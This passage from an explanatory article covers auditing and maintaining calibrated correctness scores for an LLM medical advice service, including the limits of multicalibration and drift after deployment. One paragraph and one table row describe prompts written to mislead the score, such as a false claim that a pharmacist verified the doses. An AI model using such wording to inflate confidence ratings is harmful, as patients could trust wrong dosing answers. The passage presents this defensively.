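The statistic gives little weight to small groups. If 60% of 45 answers scoring 0.80 are correct, the ratio is 3.4. If 78% of 5,000 such answers are correct, it is 3.5. The two-point gap in the large group therefore ranks above the 20-point gap in the small one, where a wrong answer might be far more dangerous. Guy and colleagues also note that when the score is badly off overall, the statistic mostly reflects that overall error. It is most informative once the larger errors are gone, and the table of contexts should always accompany it.

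### Which distances an audit can measure

A score's distance from multicalibration is the smallest average change that would make it perfectly calibrated in every listed group. This distance would be useful to know, but Derhake, Devic and colleagues prove in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* that in general no finite number of labels is enough to measure it. Their example has three equally common cases and two groups.

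| Case | Groups | True probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A and B | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | B | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Half of the answers in each group are correct, so the score is perfectly multicalibrated and the distance is 0. If the true probability in case 3 is 0.801 instead, the average in B becomes 0.5005. Raising B's scores to match would give case 2 a different score from case 1, which breaks the calibration in A. Only the true probabilities are now exactly calibrated in both groups, and they are about 0.30 away from the original scores on average. Labels can never rule out a difference of 0.001, or of a millionth, so we can't use them to determine whether the distance is 0 or 0.30.

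A weaker measure is the largest of the groups' distances from calibration, each weighted by the group's size. It barely changes in the example, so we can estimate it from labels. But the example also shows that a score can have a low value on this measure without being close to one that is calibrated in all groups at once.

Derhake and colleagues remove the sudden jump by also requiring calibration on every intersection of groups. Case 2 then has to be right by itself, and the distance is about 0.30 both before and after the small change. This stricter distance can be estimated if there are only a few combinations of groups and each is reasonably common. But k groups can form nearly 2^k combinations, and in the worst case the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 2^(k/2), which is about a million for 40 groups.

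An audit can therefore support the claim that a score is about right on medicines and about right on children, but it cannot show that the score is close to a perfectly multicalibrated one. The best protection is to add a row for every overlap that matters and has enough answers, as the staff did for children's doses.

### What can go wrong after the audit

| Change | Likely error | Response |
|---|---|---|
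| New mix of prompts | Too high if questions get harder, too low if they get easier | Track how common each context is, and grade a new sample when this changes |
| New model version | Either direction | Audit again before release |
| Changed sampling settings | Often too high if answers become more random | Treat as a new version |
| Prompts written to mislead the score | Too high | Test with such prompts, and never rely on the score alone for dangerous requests |
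| Drifting group labels | Too high for missed members of an unreliable group | Sort a fixed set of prompts again every month and compare |
| Question in no listed context | Unknown | Give these questions their own group and audit row |

Michael and colleagues found that models are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. The signs in the first row follow from this finding and apply to whatever part of the pattern remains after the correction.

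A more accurate model does not necessarily have better confidence scores. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than calibrated random guessing. The study compared different models rather than versions of one, but it shows why the staff can't tell from an improvement in accuracy whether the corrected scores will be too high or too low. If a new version is right more often but its initial scores stay the same, the old correction will leave them too low. If its initial scores rise but its accuracy doesn't, the corrected scores will be too high.

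The effect of sampling settings depends on the initial score. More random sampling tends to produce more wrong answers, but a score based only on the question stays the same. A score based on agreement between answers falls, possibly by more than accuracy does. Fedorova and colleagues generated all their answers at temperature 0, the least random setting, so their results don't show how well such a correction holds at other settings.

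Detommaso and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for prompts distributed like those in the calibration set, not for adversarial prompts, which are deliberately misleading. A user might add "a pharmacist has verified every dose below", which could make a model more likely to rate the answer correct. A user might also phrase a question about a dose so that the annotator doesn't recognise it as one. Keeping the user's wording out of the scoring call would prevent some of these problems.

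Multicalibration also places no condition on questions outside every group, so the score can be miscalibrated on them. Derhake and colleagues add that even if the groups cover every question, the score can still be miscalibrated overall. One of the groups should therefore always be "all answers".

### When the mix of questions changes

Multicalibration does offer protection against some changes in the mix. Let w(x) be how many times as common a pair x is in the new mix as in the old one. The average error in the new mix is then

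E[ w(X) · (Y − f(X)) ], averaged over the old mix.

If w is a sum of one number for each group a pair belongs to, this splits into the groups' average errors, which are all zero, so the score stays right on average without new labels. Multiaccuracy is enough for this, and multicalibration extends the same argument to each score level. Guy and colleagues call this benefit "universal adaptability".

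In the example of state capitals and citations, suppose the share of questions about citations grows from 50% to 80%. The share of correct answers then falls from 80% to 69.8%. A constant score of 0.80 is now about ten points too high, but the separate scores of 0.97 for capitals and 0.63 for citations are still right, and their average across all questions falls to 0.698.

The argument fails if the questions change within a group, for instance if users start asking for citations in a more obscure field. It also fails if only Spanish questions about law become more common, because no combination of one number for Spanish and one for law describes that change. And it doesn't apply if the same answer becomes more or less likely to be correct, which can happen when a medical guideline changes. Such changes can make corrected scores worse than raw ones, as happened with some scores on a new question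 set in Fedorova and colleagues' transfer tests.

Errors that were tolerable in a rare group can also become important if the group becomes more common. A typical miss of 0.32 in a group with 1% of the pairs adds at most 0.003 to the overall average error, but it can add up to 0.064 if the group grows to 20% of the pairs.

### Updating from a stream of outcomes

Online methods adjust the score after each graded answer instead of fitting it once. The simplest version keeps one adjustment for a context, adds it to the initial score, and updates it by

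new adjustment = old adjustment + η · (Y − score),

where η is a small step size. With η = 0.02 and a score of 0.80, a correct answer raises the adjustment by 0.004 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.016. These balance when 80% of the answers are correct. If accuracy drops to 60%, the score covers half the distance in about 35 graded answers, but afterwards it keeps fluctuating by about five points. A step size of 0.005 halves the fluctuation and makes the adaptation four times as slow.

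This rule guarantees a limit on the average error even if future answers don't resemble past ones. After T answers, the adjustment has moved by η times the sum of the errors, so the average error equals that movement divided by ηT. The adjustment can't move much beyond 1 in either direction, because once a score reaches 0 or 1, any further error pushes it back. With η = 0.02, the average error after 5,000 answers is therefore at most about 0.01.

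Full online multicalibration keeps a running total of errors for every group and score level, and chooses each new score so that no total can grow quickly. Fedorova and colleagues suggest online methods for services that start without a labelled dataset and collect answers as people use the model. However, Derhake and colleagues cite work suggesting that keeping the distance to exact multicalibration small online may be intractable.

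An average over time can hide errors, as an average over subjects can. A score that is ten points too high in spring and ten points too low in autumn has an average error of zero. The method also needs outcomes, which in medicine may take weeks to arrive. If the outcomes come from complaints, wrong answers will be overrepresented and the scores will become too low, so the service should still grade a random sample.

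### A statement of validity

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that researchers should report a calibration score beside their main performance measure, and point out that most benchmarks already supply the confidence and correctness this requires. A single benchmark figure would not be enough for users of the medical service, however. As *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* stresses, calibration belongs to a score together with a distribution of questions. A published statement should therefore describe those questions and say where the score is weak. Based on the invented audit above, it could read:

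> Among answers that score about 0.80, about 80% are correct, meaning that a nurse or pharmacist finds no factual error when checking them against the treatment guidelines in force in November 2026. This statement covers answers that the October 2026 version of the model gives to patients and clinicians using this service, at its current sampling settings. In November 2026, staff graded 3,000 randomly chosen answers that they had not used to fit the score. The average score was within one percentage point of the share correct for questions about medicines or doses, questions about children, questions in Spanish and questions from clinicians. The sampling margin in these contexts is three to four points, and wider for any particular range of scores. The score is probably about seven points too high for questions of more than 100 words. For children's doses it may be as much as 16 points too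 high, so a pharmacist should check these answers whatever their score. Answers in Haitian Creole have no score, because staff have graded too few of them. Nobody has tested the score on prompts written to make it inaccurate. This statement expires on 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, the sampling settings or the method of sorting questions changes.
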